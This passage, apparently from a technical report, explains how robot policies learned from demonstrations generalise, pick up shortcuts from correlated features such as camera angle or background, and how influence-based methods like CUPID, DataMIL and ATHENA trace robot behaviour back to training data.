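A robot that follows instructions is usually safer, because people can correct it. But the test also shows that an instruction can override a good habit in the training data, since the robot put dishes in the rubbish when told to. Similarly, a robot trained on a thousand recordings of waiting for a child to let go of a cup might still grasp the cup if a parent said "take that cup now".

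### The air fryer

In the best-known demonstration of π0.7, Physical Intelligence asked it to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, though the company hadn't collected any recordings of a robot cooking with one. The robot did part of the task after a few false starts, but didn't finish. It did much better when a person talked it through the task step by step. The company then used these spoken instructions to train a second model to instruct the robot, and the robot could do the task without a person's help.

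The company wanted to know how the robot had learned what an air fryer was. Ai and colleagues report that "after a lot of searching" they found two of their own recordings in which a robot closes an air fryer. They also found recordings of an air fryer in DROID, a public dataset included in the training data. They think the robot's knowledge came from these recordings combined with images and text from the web.

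The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* looked more closely at the DROID video, in which a robot arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside. The article argues that this is very close to putting a sweet potato inside, although the company described the recordings as quite different from what its robot did. The criticism is fair, but the DROID arm was a different machine, and transferring a skill to a new robot and object is useful even if the task isn't completely new.

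Ai and colleagues admit that they can't be certain which tasks are new to the robot, because their dataset is so large that a related skill may appear under another label or in the background of another task. They argue that generalisation means combining familiar skills, and that it makes little practical difference whether the result is truly new. That is probably right for a customer who just wants the robot to cook a sweet potato.

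Whether a task was in the training data makes a big difference for assurance. Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60 to 80 per cent on unseen tasks or unfamiliar combinations of task and robot, and often over 90 per cent on tasks in the training data. A maker therefore needs to know which tasks the data covers. The company that assembled the dataset had to search hard to find the examples of air fryers in it, so an outside assessor would have little chance of establishing whether it contained a child's hand behind a glass.

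### Does data matter more than code?

Supporters of the view that data is the program often claim that data affects a robot more than its code does. To test the claim, one can compare experiments that changed the data and kept the training method fixed with experiments that did the reverse. Scores and success rates are both on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Study | What changed | Lowest result | Highest result |
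|---|---|---|---|
| **Data changed** | | | |
| Shi and colleagues | Which tenth of the dataset the model learned from | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Shi and colleagues | Pretraining demonstrations, from none to a million | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Xie and colleagues | One camera or five, 25 demonstrations | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Guo and colleagues | Worse or Better operators, 25-second limit | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| **Method changed** | | | |
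| Lin and colleagues | How much of the image network the team retrained | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Lin and colleagues | Size of the image network | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Lin and colleagues | Size of the network that generates movements | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Xie and colleagues | Coordinates for the robot's movements | 0.27 | 0.42 |

The largest range of scores by far comes from changing the training method. Lin and colleagues built their pouring policy on an image network that had already learned from a large collection of pictures. They used the same starting network and the same roughly 1,800 demonstrations each time. The policy scored 0.90 when they retrained the whole image network, 0.72 when they used a less computationally demanding technique that adjusts only a small number of added weights, and 0.00 when they left the image network unchanged and trained only the rest of the policy.

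The choice of coordinates can also affect performance. Xie and colleagues described the same movements relative to either the robot's fixed base or its moving gripper. On the Square task, with 25 demonstrations from five cameras, the success rate was 42 per cent with base coordinates and 27 per cent with gripper coordinates. Using gripper coordinates cancelled out nearly all the benefit of the four extra cameras.

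These results refute the claim that data always matters more, but they don't prove that code matters more. Each team decided how far to vary the data or the method, and the tasks differ, so the ranges aren't directly comparable. Lin and colleagues could have made the data look more important by comparing 32 places with none. Tesla's comparison favoured data because it set ten times more data against incremental changes to the model.

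Some experiments can't be neatly classified as tests of data or of method. When Lin and colleagues trained the image network from scratch, the policy scored only 0.03. Training from scratch is a change of method, but it also deprived the policy of everything the network would have learned from earlier pictures. The labels in π0.7 are data that people add to recordings, but they help only if developers design the model to use them. Shi and colleagues used new code to produce better data by adjusting the speed of recorded movements.

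Reinforcement learning makes the effects of data and training method even harder to separate. Physical Intelligence had used it to train specialist models for laundry, espresso making and box building, which learned partly from their own attempts. The company then added recordings of those attempts to π0.7's training data. Without any reinforcement learning of its own, π0.7 matched the specialists' success rates on these tasks, and it completed the hardest laundry and the boxes faster than they did.

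The evidence better supports a narrower claim. Once a developer has a training method that works, better data is often a reliable way to improve the robot, and some things, such as which container is for dishes, can be learned only from data, whatever network the robot uses. But whether a recording helps, and how much, depends on the training method. If the cup robot's maker writes a requirement for 50 demonstrations in each of 32 kitchens, it should therefore specify the training method too, and test the robot again whenever the data or the method changes.

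## How a robot learns the wrong rule from its data

A policy can learn a rule that its makers didn't intend, even with a good training method and plenty of data. Suppose the cup robot's maker records operators waiting while a small hand holds a cup. To avoid endangering children, the maker uses a dummy hand in its own test kitchen and stops each recording before the hand lets go. All its other recordings come from homes. A policy could reproduce the recorded actions by waiting whenever it detects a small hand. It could reproduce them equally well by waiting whenever it detects the test kitchen's wallpaper, but then it wouldn't wait for a child in a home. The wallpaper would be a shortcut, an irrelevant feature that a policy relies on because it coincided with the right action in training.

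### Braking because the brake light is on

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by behaviour cloning from images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict most of the recorded braking from the light alone. But when the network drives the car, the light stays off until it brakes, so it may never start braking for a pedestrian. If the developers cover the dashboard, the network has to learn from the road and drives better.

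This example is only an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in several simulated tasks. In the video game Pong, they displayed the player's previous move as a small number on the screen. The policy trained with this number predicted an expert's moves more accurately on recordings held back from training, but scored fewer points when it played. They also cite an earlier experiment in which policies learned to drive in the game Grand Theft Auto V:

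| Policy's input | Error on held-out recordings | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and the car's past path | 0.834 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Images only | 0.989 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

The policy with the lower prediction error drove only about half as far as the other. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, so the difference in distance is the clearer result.

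The cup robot could make a similar mistake if its policy received its own recent movements as input. At 50 pairs a second, a three-second wait contains 150 pairs. The operator stops the arm in the first, and the arm is already still in the other 149. A policy that repeated its last action would be right in more than 99 per cent of these pairs, but it would never stop for a hand.

DAgger can correct this kind of mistake because the expert also supplies actions for situations where a pedestrian is close and the brake light is off. De Haan and colleagues propose a method that requires fewer answers from the expert. They train one network that can run with any of its inputs hidden, find situations where the resulting policies disagree, and ask the expert only about those. If no expert can answer, they run the policies and keep the one that performs best. This is fine in a video game, but testing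 driving policies this way could injure pedestrians.

### Told to move a spoon, it picked up a Coke can

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) found shortcuts in policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, which pools over a million recordings from many laboratories. In a simulator, they told three of these policies to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently picked up a Coke can instead.

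The spoon task comes from Bridge, one of the pooled datasets, and the Coke task comes from another, RT-1. Each laboratory has its own furniture, cameras and robot, so a policy can often identify which dataset an image resembles. It can then predict the task without using the instruction.

To find out how separate the datasets are, Xing and colleagues examined 27 of them. They used pretrained networks to convert the first image of each recording into a list of numbers, then measured the distance $d$ between pairs of images. They defined the closeness of two images as $e^{-td^2}$, which is 1 for identical images and approaches 0 as the images become more different. The constant $t$ sets how quickly it falls. They then defined two measures:

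- The diversity of a dataset is 1 divided by the average closeness of two images from that dataset.
- The disparity of the whole collection is 1 divided by the average closeness of two images from different datasets.

The robot datasets were far less diverse than ordinary image collections. Even DROID, which was designed for variety, was less diverse by several orders of magnitude. Most of the 27 datasets contained fewer than ten tasks, and less than 4 per cent of the possible pairs of datasets had any task in common. Some datasets had the same problem internally. In one from Berkeley, people moved around behind the robot during the recording period, so the background changed along with the task.

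### Measuring how well a camera angle predicts the task

Xing and colleagues use information theory to explain why low diversity and high disparity encourage shortcuts. Let $u$ be the object that the instruction names and $v$ the camera viewpoint. The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. It is 0 if there is only one possible value, 1 for two equally likely values and 2 for four. The mutual information $I(u,v)$ is the number of bits that one feature reveals about the other. Its normalised version is

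$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)},$$

which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other.

Suppose a developer pools two equally large datasets that have no objects or viewpoints in common, and that within each dataset any object is equally likely to appear from any of its viewpoints. The viewpoint then reveals which dataset an image came from, but nothing else about the object, so $I(u,v)$ is exactly 1 bit. Let $C$ be the sum of the four entropies inside the datasets (objects and viewpoints in each). Pooling adds 1 bit to the average entropy of each feature, so

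$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2}{C/2+2} = \frac{4}{C+4}.$$

With one object and one viewpoint per dataset, $C$ is 0 and the result is 1, so the viewpoint identifies the object perfectly. With four equally likely objects and four equally likely viewpoints per dataset, $C$ is $4 \times 2 = 8$ and the result is 1/3. The viewpoint still rules out half of the eight objects, but the policy needs the instruction to choose among the other four.

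Sharing an object between the datasets helps too. Go back to one object per viewpoint, and add a third object filmed from both. If the four combinations of object and viewpoint are equally common, the third object makes up half of the data and the other two a quarter each. The objects then have an entropy of 1.5 bits, the viewpoints 1 bit and the combinations 2 bits. Therefore

$$I = 1.5 + 1 - 2 = 0.5, \qquad \bar I = \frac{2 \times 0.5}{1.5 + 1} = 0.4.$$

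One extra object has reduced the normalised mutual information from 1 to 0.4.

Xing and colleagues also give an upper limit on $\bar I$ for overlapping datasets, which falls to zero when both contain all the same objects and viewpoints. This is too optimistic, because their proof holds only if the shared values are equally common in both datasets. Suppose one dataset has 90 per cent mugs and 90 per cent daylight, and the other has 90 per cent glasses and 90 per cent lamplight. Even if object and light are independent within each dataset, 41 per cent of the pooled recordings show mugs in daylight and 41 per cent show glasses in lamplight. The light therefore predicts the object 82 per cent of the time, and $\bar I$ is about 0.32. This data would pass a test for pairwise coverage alone, so the maker would also need to require balance for each pair.

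### Why training favours the camera angle

When the instruction and the viewpoint predict the action equally well, a policy could use either. Xing and colleagues argue that it tends to use whichever differs more between the datasets. In Open X-Embodiment, the images differ more than the instructions, because laboratories look very different but often use similar instructions, such as picking up or opening something.

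They support this with a simple linear model, and a small example shows how strong the effect can be. Let the correct action $y$ be $+1$ for one task and $-1$ for the other. The instruction is a number $u = \pm 1$, and the viewpoint is a number $v = \pm 10$, because the images differ ten times as much. In training, $u$ and $v$ always have the same sign as $y$. The policy predicts

$$\hat y = w_1 u + w_2 v.$$

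If both weights start at zero, ordinary training on squared error leads to $w_1 = 1/101$ and $w_2 = 10/101$. The prediction for the first task is then $1/101 + 100/101 = 1$, which is exactly right. But if someone gives the first instruction from the second viewpoint, the prediction is

$$\frac{1}{101} - \frac{100}{101} \approx -0.98,$$

so the policy does almost exactly what it learned for the other task. Real policies aren't linear, so this shows only a tendency, but the policy has no training error at all and still goes wrong as soon as the pairing changes.

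### More viewpoints can make things worse

Xing and colleagues tested their explanation in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks. The robot had to put a bowl on a plate from one of ten starting positions. In training, they paired two groups of positions with different ranges of camera angles, then swapped the ranges for testing. Reviewers watched videos of the tests and scored each for shortcut behaviour. They gave 1 if the robot clearly did the task paired with that camera angle in training, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it attempted the correct task, even if it failed.

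The team tested three policies, including π0, an earlier relative of π0.7. All three relied completely on the shortcut when the two ranges of angles were narrow and far apart. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together reduced the shortcut scores, and eventually the robots began to succeed in the swapped tests. More starting positions per group also helped, except for the one policy that took no instructions.

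In another experiment, the team increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each of the ten tasks its own. This reduced one model's success in unseen combinations to zero. With two viewpoints shared by five tasks each, and all tasks equally common, the normalised mutual information is

$$\frac{2 \times 1}{\log_2 10 + 1} \approx 0.46.$$

With ten viewpoints it is 1, because each viewpoint appears in only one task. A data requirement that specified only ten camera angles would have favoured the worse dataset. Xie and colleagues, by contrast, filmed every demonstration from all five cameras, so the camera angle gave no information about the task.

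### Linking separate datasets

Xing and colleagues then tried a real robot arm with two cameras. They recorded 20 demonstrations of moving a tissue bag, all from the left camera, and 20 of moving a snack bag, all from the right. Both bags were on the table every time. After fine-tuning π0 on these recordings, they swapped the cameras. They also trained versions with two kinds of extra data:

| Training data | Shortcut degree | Success in unseen combinations |
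|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The same, plus a third object filmed from both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| The same two objects, plus generated images from the other camera's position | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The third object worked best, although its recordings never showed the tissue bag from the right or the snack bag from the left. The robot was tested ten times on each of these two unseen combinations, and its successes rose from about 4 in 20 to 15 in 20. Some of this improvement could have come from having more demonstrations, since the team didn't test an equal amount of extra data without the link. But more data of the old kind would probably not have eliminated the shortcut, because the task could still have been predicted perfectly from the camera position.

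The generated images are useful when a developer can't make new recordings. Xing and colleagues also tried cutting objects out of images and swapping them between scenes, which reduced the shortcut degree from 0.8 to 0.25 on a real robot and from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation. Nobody knows whether this would work for all of Open X-Embodiment, where the cost and the errors in edited images could be serious problems. They also say they can't identify which shortcuts a policy has learned from such a large collection.

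The cup robot's maker could link its own datasets by recording ordinary cups in the test kitchen with no hand present. A policy that always waited there would then fit the data badly. But the robot could still learn to wait only when it detected both a hand and the test kitchen, so the maker should record the dummy hand in some homes too.

### When the instruction hardly matters

Shortcuts can go unnoticed for years if everyone uses the same tests. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's standard tests repeat the training tasks, with the objects moved so slightly that people can hardly see the difference. Leading models succeeded in over 90 per cent of these tests, but their success rates fell to almost zero when the team moved objects further or changed the task. When the team removed a bottle of salad dressing that the robot was supposed to pick up, the gripper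 still closed where the bottle usually stood. With the bottle back in place, the robot picked it up even when the instruction was "xxx".

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested seven kinds of change and found that rewording the instructions did less harm than almost any other. To check whether this was because the models understood language well, the team gave one model, OpenVLA-OFT, blank instructions, and its success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When the team told models to pick up a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robots still tended to go for the original object.

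*LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6 per cent of trials on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8 per cent for a model trained with them. *LangGap* (2026) points out that tests such as LIBERO usually have only one task for each arrangement of objects, so a policy can identify the task from the arrangement alone. It provides 99 tasks in which the same arrangement comes with several different instructions.

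A robot that fails when its setup changes hasn't necessarily learned a shortcut. When Fei and colleagues moved the camera, π0's success rate fell from 94.2 to 15.8 per cent, but the images may have been too unfamiliar. To detect a shortcut, testers need to combine familiar things in a new way and record what the robot tries to do. If it knows two tasks and does the wrong one, unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the failure.

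*RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that succeeded in 96.75 per cent of the standard LIBERO tests and, without further training, in 80.03 per cent of the LIBERO-Plus tests. π0's scores for the seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus average about 56 per cent. The newer model is clearly more robust to these changes, but none of them involves asking for a different object in a familiar scene, so a model could score well and still ignore such a request.

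### Same failure, different causes

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used two tests to separate different shortcuts in six models. The researchers first swapped the positions of the requested object and another object. Then they put the objects back and asked for a different one. Three models sent the robot where it had always reached in that scene during training, whatever the instruction. The other three, all from the π family, mostly sent it where the requested object had been during training, so they used the instruction as a cue for a location rather than an object.

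In one of these models, π0.5, the parts of the network that process an object's name responded to the object's new position, but the arm still usually went to the old one. Zhang and colleagues blocked different connections inside the network to find out why. By a strict count, the unaltered model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. It never reached the object when they stopped information about the instruction from passing through the image to the action, but it did so in 64 trials when they instead blocked the direct connection from instruction to action.

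With the direct connection blocked, the robot still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials in the original scenes. The object was at the remembered location in those scenes, so no test there could have revealed the conflict. Zhang and colleagues used this finding to adjust the model while it ran, without retraining it. On one set of tasks with moved objects, success rose from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent, but most attempts still failed.

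Data composition isn't the only cause of shortcuts either. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, repeated Xing's viewpoint experiment with more models, training all of them on the same data. They also tried a new training method called task scrubbing. An extra network tries to identify the task from the image alone, while training changes how the policy processes images so as to make this harder. The instruction then becomes the more dependable cue. In the tests with swapped viewpoints, the results were:

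| Model | Did the wrong task, ordinary training | Success, ordinary training | Did the wrong task, task scrubbing | Success, task scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 99% | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 0% | 28% | 28% |
| MiniVLA | 100% | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| SmolVLA | 0% | 10% | 0% | 73% |

SmolVLA avoided the shortcut without any special training, even though it is much smaller than π0. But it still failed nine times in ten, so a shortcut rate of zero doesn't mean that a robot works. SmolVLA has also taken shortcuts in other tests. It was one of the three models that ignored changed instructions in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, and on a real robot it did the wrong task in 27.5 per cent of trials when both the cup's colour and the background had been correlated with the task in training.

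Task scrubbing eliminated those errors on the real robot. However, it reduced π0.5's success at the original combinations from 66 to 45 per cent, and it failed completely in one of that model's three training runs. The team also chose how strongly to apply the method partly by checking success in unseen combinations. A developer would therefore need to test new combinations before using the method to fix the errors those tests reveal.

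Gerigk and colleagues also found a way to estimate the risk of a shortcut without running the robot. They give the model a recorded image from one task with the instruction from the other, and read the internal numbers $h$ from which it computes its action. They compare these with the averages for the task in the instruction, $c_{\text{task}}$, and for the task that went with the image, $c_{\text{cue}}$:

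$$m = \frac{\lVert h - c_{\text{task}}\rVert - \lVert h - c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}} - c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}.$$

The score is $-1$ if the numbers match the instructed task and $+1$ if they match the other one. Across 21 combinations of model and camera angle, this score closely tracked how often the robots did the wrong task. It works as an early check that needs little extra work, because it uses existing recordings, but the team tried it only on pairs of tasks and needed access to the network's internal numbers.

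### Tests that break the pairings

The cup robot's maker can't detect a shortcut by holding back some of its recordings and measuring the policy's error on them. If the dummy hand appears only in the test kitchen, a policy that waits when it sees a hand and one that waits when it sees the kitchen's wallpaper could produce the same action for every recording, so their errors would be equal however many recordings the maker held back. An independent verification team that used the same places and props would have the same problem, even if it hid its data from the developers.

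The maker has to test the combinations that are missing from its data:

| | Test kitchen | Home |
|---|---|---|
| **Dummy hand on the cup** | In the training data: wait | New: should wait |
| **No hand** | New: should take the cup | In the training data: take the cup |

A policy that relies on the wallpaper fails both new tests. A policy that waits only when it detects both a hand and the test kitchen fails only the test in the home. This is the dangerous failure, because the robot does not wait even when it detects a hand. A maker that checked only whether the robot would take a free cup in the test kitchen would miss this failure.

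If a maker records ten tasks in ten rooms, with one room per task, 90 of the 100 combinations of task and room are missing. The maker can calculate the normalised mutual information for each pair of labelled features and test the strongest pairings first, especially where the wrong rule could hurt someone. This won't reveal a pairing in a supplier's undisclosed data, or one with a feature that nobody labelled, such as the colour of the operators' sleeves. The maker can find a shortcut based on such a pairing only if one of its tests happens to separate the two features.

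## Tracing a behaviour back to its data

If a test shows the cup robot closing its gripper on a dummy hand in someone's home, its maker will want to know why. In software written to a specification, an engineer could trace the fault to a piece of code and the requirement behind it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) proposes tracing a learned robot's successes and failures to the demonstrations that influenced them, so that developers can diagnose a fault and correct the dataset.

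Researchers look for the demonstrations responsible for a fault by estimating what retraining without them would do. Testing this directly would mean leaving out one demonstration at a time, retraining and checking whether the fault disappears. For the cup robot, the maker would have to train 500 policies and, at 25 test runs each, carry out 12,500 runs. Even then, a single demonstration in 500 usually matters so little that chance would hide its effect.

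### Influence functions

The usual tool is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s. It estimates what would happen if one training example counted slightly more:

1. Add a tiny extra weight $\epsilon$ to the loss on example $z$.
2. Estimate how far the trained parameters $\theta$ would shift.
3. Estimate how that shift would change a measure $f$ that the developer cares about, such as the error on a test image.

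Let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the loss on example $z$. The second step gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta),$$

and the third gives the influence score

$$\Psi(z) = \frac{df}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla_\theta f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \ell$ measures how the loss on $z$ changes as each parameter increases. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, hence the minus sign. The Hessian $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average training loss. Multiplying by its inverse, $H^{-1}$, makes the shift small in directions where that loss curves steeply, because moving far in those directions would sharply raise the loss on the other examples. The gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ then converts the shift into a change in $f$. Removing one of $n$ examples amounts to setting $\epsilon$ to $-1/n$, so the predicted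 change in $f$ is $-\Psi(z)/n$.

Suppose a policy consists of one number, the grip force $\theta$, and five demonstrations used 4, 4, 5, 5 and 12 newtons. If the loss on each is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$, training produces their mean, 6 newtons. Here $H$ is 1, and the gradient for the 12-newton demonstration is $6 - 12 = -6$, so $d\theta/d\epsilon = 6$. Removing that demonstration should therefore change the force by $-6/5 = -1.2$ newtons, to 4.8. Retraining on the other four actually gives 4.5.

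Now let $f$ be the squared distance from 4 newtons, the ideal grip for a paper cup. At 6 newtons, $f$ is 4 and its gradient is $2 \times (6 - 4) = 4$, so

$$\Psi = 4 \times 6 = 24, \qquad -\frac{\Psi}{5} = -4.8.$$

This predicts that $f$ will fall to $-0.8$, which is impossible for a square. The actual value is 0.25. The influence function identified the right demonstration but overestimated its effect, because it approximates every curve with a straight line.

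The calculation also takes a lot of computing power when the policy is large. For a model with 5 billion parameters, such as π0.7, the Hessian would have 25 billion billion entries. Developers reduce the computation by compressing each gradient to a few thousand numbers and using a much smaller approximate Hessian.

### From single actions to whole runs

It is hard to choose $f$ for a robot because prediction error is a poor guide to success. Success depends on hundreds of actions and on how the cups move, and nobody has recorded the right action for every situation a policy reaches.

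Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, solve this problem with test runs. They run the trained policy $m$ times and give each run $\tau$ a result $R(\tau)$ of $+1$ for success or $-1$ for failure. They then calculate $\Psi_a$, an estimate of how extra weight on a recorded pair $(s,a)$ would change the log-probability of an action $a'$ that the robot took in situation $s'$. For a whole demonstration $\xi$ and runs of $T$ steps, the score is

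$$\hat\Psi(\xi) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\tau} \frac{R(\tau)}{T} \sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi} \Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big).$$

A demonstration scores well if it made the actions in successful runs more likely, and badly if it made the actions in failed runs more likely. Calculating the score doesn't require a model of the physics, because training data changes the policy's actions but not how objects respond to them.

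Every action in a failed run gets the same $-1$, so one run isn't enough to identify which action ruined it. Only averaging over many runs separates the harmful actions from the rest. Agia and colleagues used 100 runs per task in simulation and 25 on a real robot. In simulation, the ranking of demonstrations settled after 25 to 50 runs on two tasks and 50 to 100 on the hardest.

The calculation also involves a less principled step. Agia and colleagues mostly used diffusion policies, whose log-probabilities are difficult to compute, so they needed a substitute. When they used the training loss, the highest-scoring recordings rarely resembled the situations they were supposed to explain. A measure based on the size of the network's output worked better, and earlier researchers had found that it predicted the effect of removing data more accurately. The case for these scores therefore rests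 more on experiments than on the derivation.

### A falling book and a heavy bin

One of the experiments involved a shortcut like those in the previous section. A robot arm had to pull a book from a shelf. If the book stood alone, it could pull horizontally, but if another book lay on top, it had to pull vertically or the upper book would fall. The 120 demonstrations showed each movement equally often, but not against the same backgrounds:

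| | White background | Dark background |
|---|---|---|
| **Book alone: pull horizontally** | 60 | 0 |
| **Book on top: pull vertically** | 20 | 40 |

Three in four demonstrations with a white background showed the horizontal pull. With that background, the trained policy often pulled horizontally even when a book lay on top, and it succeeded in only 44 per cent of tests. CUPID gave low scores to many of the white-background demonstrations of the horizontal pull. After the team used the scores to rebalance the data, the robot succeeded in 84 per cent of tests.

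In another task, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. The training data included 80 demonstrations of sliding the bin and 40 of picking it up and repositioning it, and the policy learned to slide it. When the team changed the distribution of weight inside the bin, a change the camera couldn't detect, the robot failed every time. When trained on data chosen by CUPID, it picked up the bin more often and succeeded in 84 to 88 per cent of tests. Methods that favoured smooth, predictable demonstrations kept too many of the sliding ones.

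This second result is harder to explain than it looks, because when a policy always fails, a tiny change in the weight of a demonstration hardly changes its success rate. An exact calculation would therefore give every demonstration a score near zero. The practical scores probably worked because they are approximate. They seem to have picked out the demonstrations that encouraged whatever the robot did in the failed runs, which may be more useful to an accident investigator than the exact scores would be.

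When a robot learned to tie a rope around a cleat from 160 demonstrations of varying quality, CUPID improved its success rate by 38 per cent on average. In simulation, how much data the team could discard depended on the task. About 15 per cent of the demonstrations were enough for lifting an object. In a harder task with two arms, a version of CUPID that also accounted for quality beat the published policy with less than a third of the 300 demonstrations. On the Square task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

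### Larger datasets and models

Calculating CUPID's scores takes about as much computation as training the policy, and Agia and colleagues applied the method to small policies that each did one task. Two other methods work on a larger scale.

Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues (2025), in *DataMIL*, wanted to find useful recordings for a new task in a large existing collection. They give each example $z_i$ a score $\tau(z_i)$ and estimate the performance of a policy trained on any subset $D'$ by adding the scores up:

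$$\hat f(D') = \sum_{z_i \in D'} \tau(z_i).$$

For a set of 50 simulated tasks, they scored the examples by training 10,000 small policies, each on about a tenth of the data chosen at random, and calculating which examples tended to be present when a policy did well. This took eight hours on eight graphics processors (GPUs). For larger policies, they calculated the effect of each example's weight by differentiating through the last part of training. This method takes three to five times as long as ordinary training, and took three to four days on four GPUs with 300,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment.

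The team then trained policies on a few demonstrations of the new task plus at most 1 per cent of the large collection. On real robots, these policies succeeded in 61 per cent of tests on average, compared with 31 per cent when the additional recordings were a random sample of the same size. Each result came from one trained policy and 10 to 39 runs per task.

DataMIL measures performance by the error on held-out demonstrations instead of by test runs. In four simulated tasks, this made the selected data only slightly worse. Avoiding test runs makes the method cheaper and safer, but less suitable for investigating a fault, because the held-out demonstrations show only what an operator did and not the situations the robot got into by itself.

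*ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends CUPID's approach to π0, which has billions of parameters. It compresses the gradients more efficiently and keeps only the most important directions of the Hessian. For 50 simulated tasks with 9.3 hours of demonstrations, this cut the computation from 8,054.6 to 25.7 GPU-hours.

| Success rate | All data | Part of the data, chosen by ATHENA |
|---|---|---|
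| 50 simulated tasks, standard scenes | 43.4% | 43.4% (half kept) |
| 50 simulated tasks, randomised scenes | 15.4% | 17.3% (half kept) |
| Six tasks on real robots | 60.0% | 68.0% (two-thirds kept) |

The last row compares about 90 successes in 150 runs with 102, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison with a policy trained on a random two-thirds of the data is more convincing, since that policy succeeded in only 50 per cent of runs.

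These costs are low enough for the cup robot's maker. Its half a million recorded pairs are nearly as many as Xu and colleagues processed, so scoring them would take about a day on one GPU. Scoring a supplier's data would be another matter. If the cost rose in proportion to the hours of recording, Xiaomi's 100,000 hours of hand-held data would take

$$\frac{25.7}{9.34} \times 100{,}000 \approx 275{,}000 \text{ GPU-hours}.$$

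A large company could afford this, but a customer couldn't do it without the recordings. Xu and colleagues tested only fine-tuning data, and say their scores may not carry over to pretraining.

### How well the scores predict retraining

All these results come from retraining a policy on a whole selected set. This tests whether the scores are good enough to choose hundreds of demonstrations at once. It is a much weaker test of whether the score of any single demonstration is right, which an engineer tracing an accident would need to know.

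Dass and colleagues found that scores for individual examples are noisy, because training uses each example only a few times, so they scored short sequences or whole recordings instead. *Quality over Quantity* (2026), which also measures the effect of examples on held-out error, pools the scores within each recording. A pooled score may identify a relevant 20-second demonstration, but it doesn't show which moment in it taught the robot to keep closing its gripper.

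An engineer can't easily check a score by watching the recording. In DataMIL, the most helpful and most harmful recordings often looked alike and came from the same robot or dataset. Small differences in the actions presumably mattered, but Dass and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

Xu and colleagues calculated scores for π0 and used them to remove 10 per cent of the data. In standard scenes, this raised π0's success rate only from 43.4 to 44.7 per cent, but it raised that of a different model, π0.5, from 57.0 to 67.3 per cent. If the scores mainly captured how π0 used each recording, π0 should have gained more than π0.5. They may instead detect recordings that are bad for almost any policy. Agia and colleagues suggest something similar, because data chosen for their small policies also improved π0. A score that applies to every policy would help with cleaning a dataset, but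 it couldn't explain why one policy behaved as it did.

Several studies of simpler scoring methods have shown that finding a faulty recording doesn't guarantee a better robot. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) tested seven such methods on data with deliberately added defects. Methods that examined only actions missed the structural errors, and removing the recordings they flagged didn't improve the policy. Two methods that detected defects equally well could produce policies of very different quality. *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (2026) compared four measures, including jerkiness and path length, by training ten policies with each. None of the measures found a usable signal, although the data demonstrably contained one.

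*What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) recommends judging a method for scoring demonstrations by the policy that results from using it. It also recommends cutting all demonstrations to the same length before scoring them. Defective demonstrations may be longer or shorter than good ones, so a method could detect the length instead of the defect.

### Groups of demonstrations

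Adding up individual scores works badly when demonstrations overlap. Suppose only two of the cup robot's recordings show a person reaching from behind the kettle, and either one is enough to teach the robot to wait. Removing only one changes nothing, so both get a score near zero. A maker that removed both because of their low scores would lose the behaviour.

Even without overlap, the estimates get worse as the group grows. In the grip-force example, removing $k$ of $n$ demonstrations changes the mean by $n/(n-k)$ times the predicted amount, so removing half the dataset would change it by twice the prediction.

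Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TUCO*, try to account for overlap. For each demonstration, they keep a list of its estimated effects on every test run instead of combining them into one score. If demonstrations A and B both support the same run, and C supports a different one slightly less, adding up the scores favours A and B. TUCO gives C extra credit for covering something new. It does this by splitting each list $x_i$ into two parts,

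$$x_i = u_i\,\hat y + z_i,$$

where $\hat y$ is the list of results, scaled to length 1. The number $u_i$ measures how much the demonstration supports success overall, and $z_i$ describes which runs it affects. TUCO adds demonstrations one at a time, favouring those with a high $u_i$ and a $z_i$ unlike those already chosen.

Zhu and colleagues compared the methods on three real-robot tasks, with 40 runs per task. Every policy except one learned from ten real demonstrations plus simulated ones:

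| Simulated demonstrations | Peg | StackCube | CupCake | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 35% | 0% | 16.7% |
| All 1,200 | 17.5% | 40% | 20% | 25.8% |
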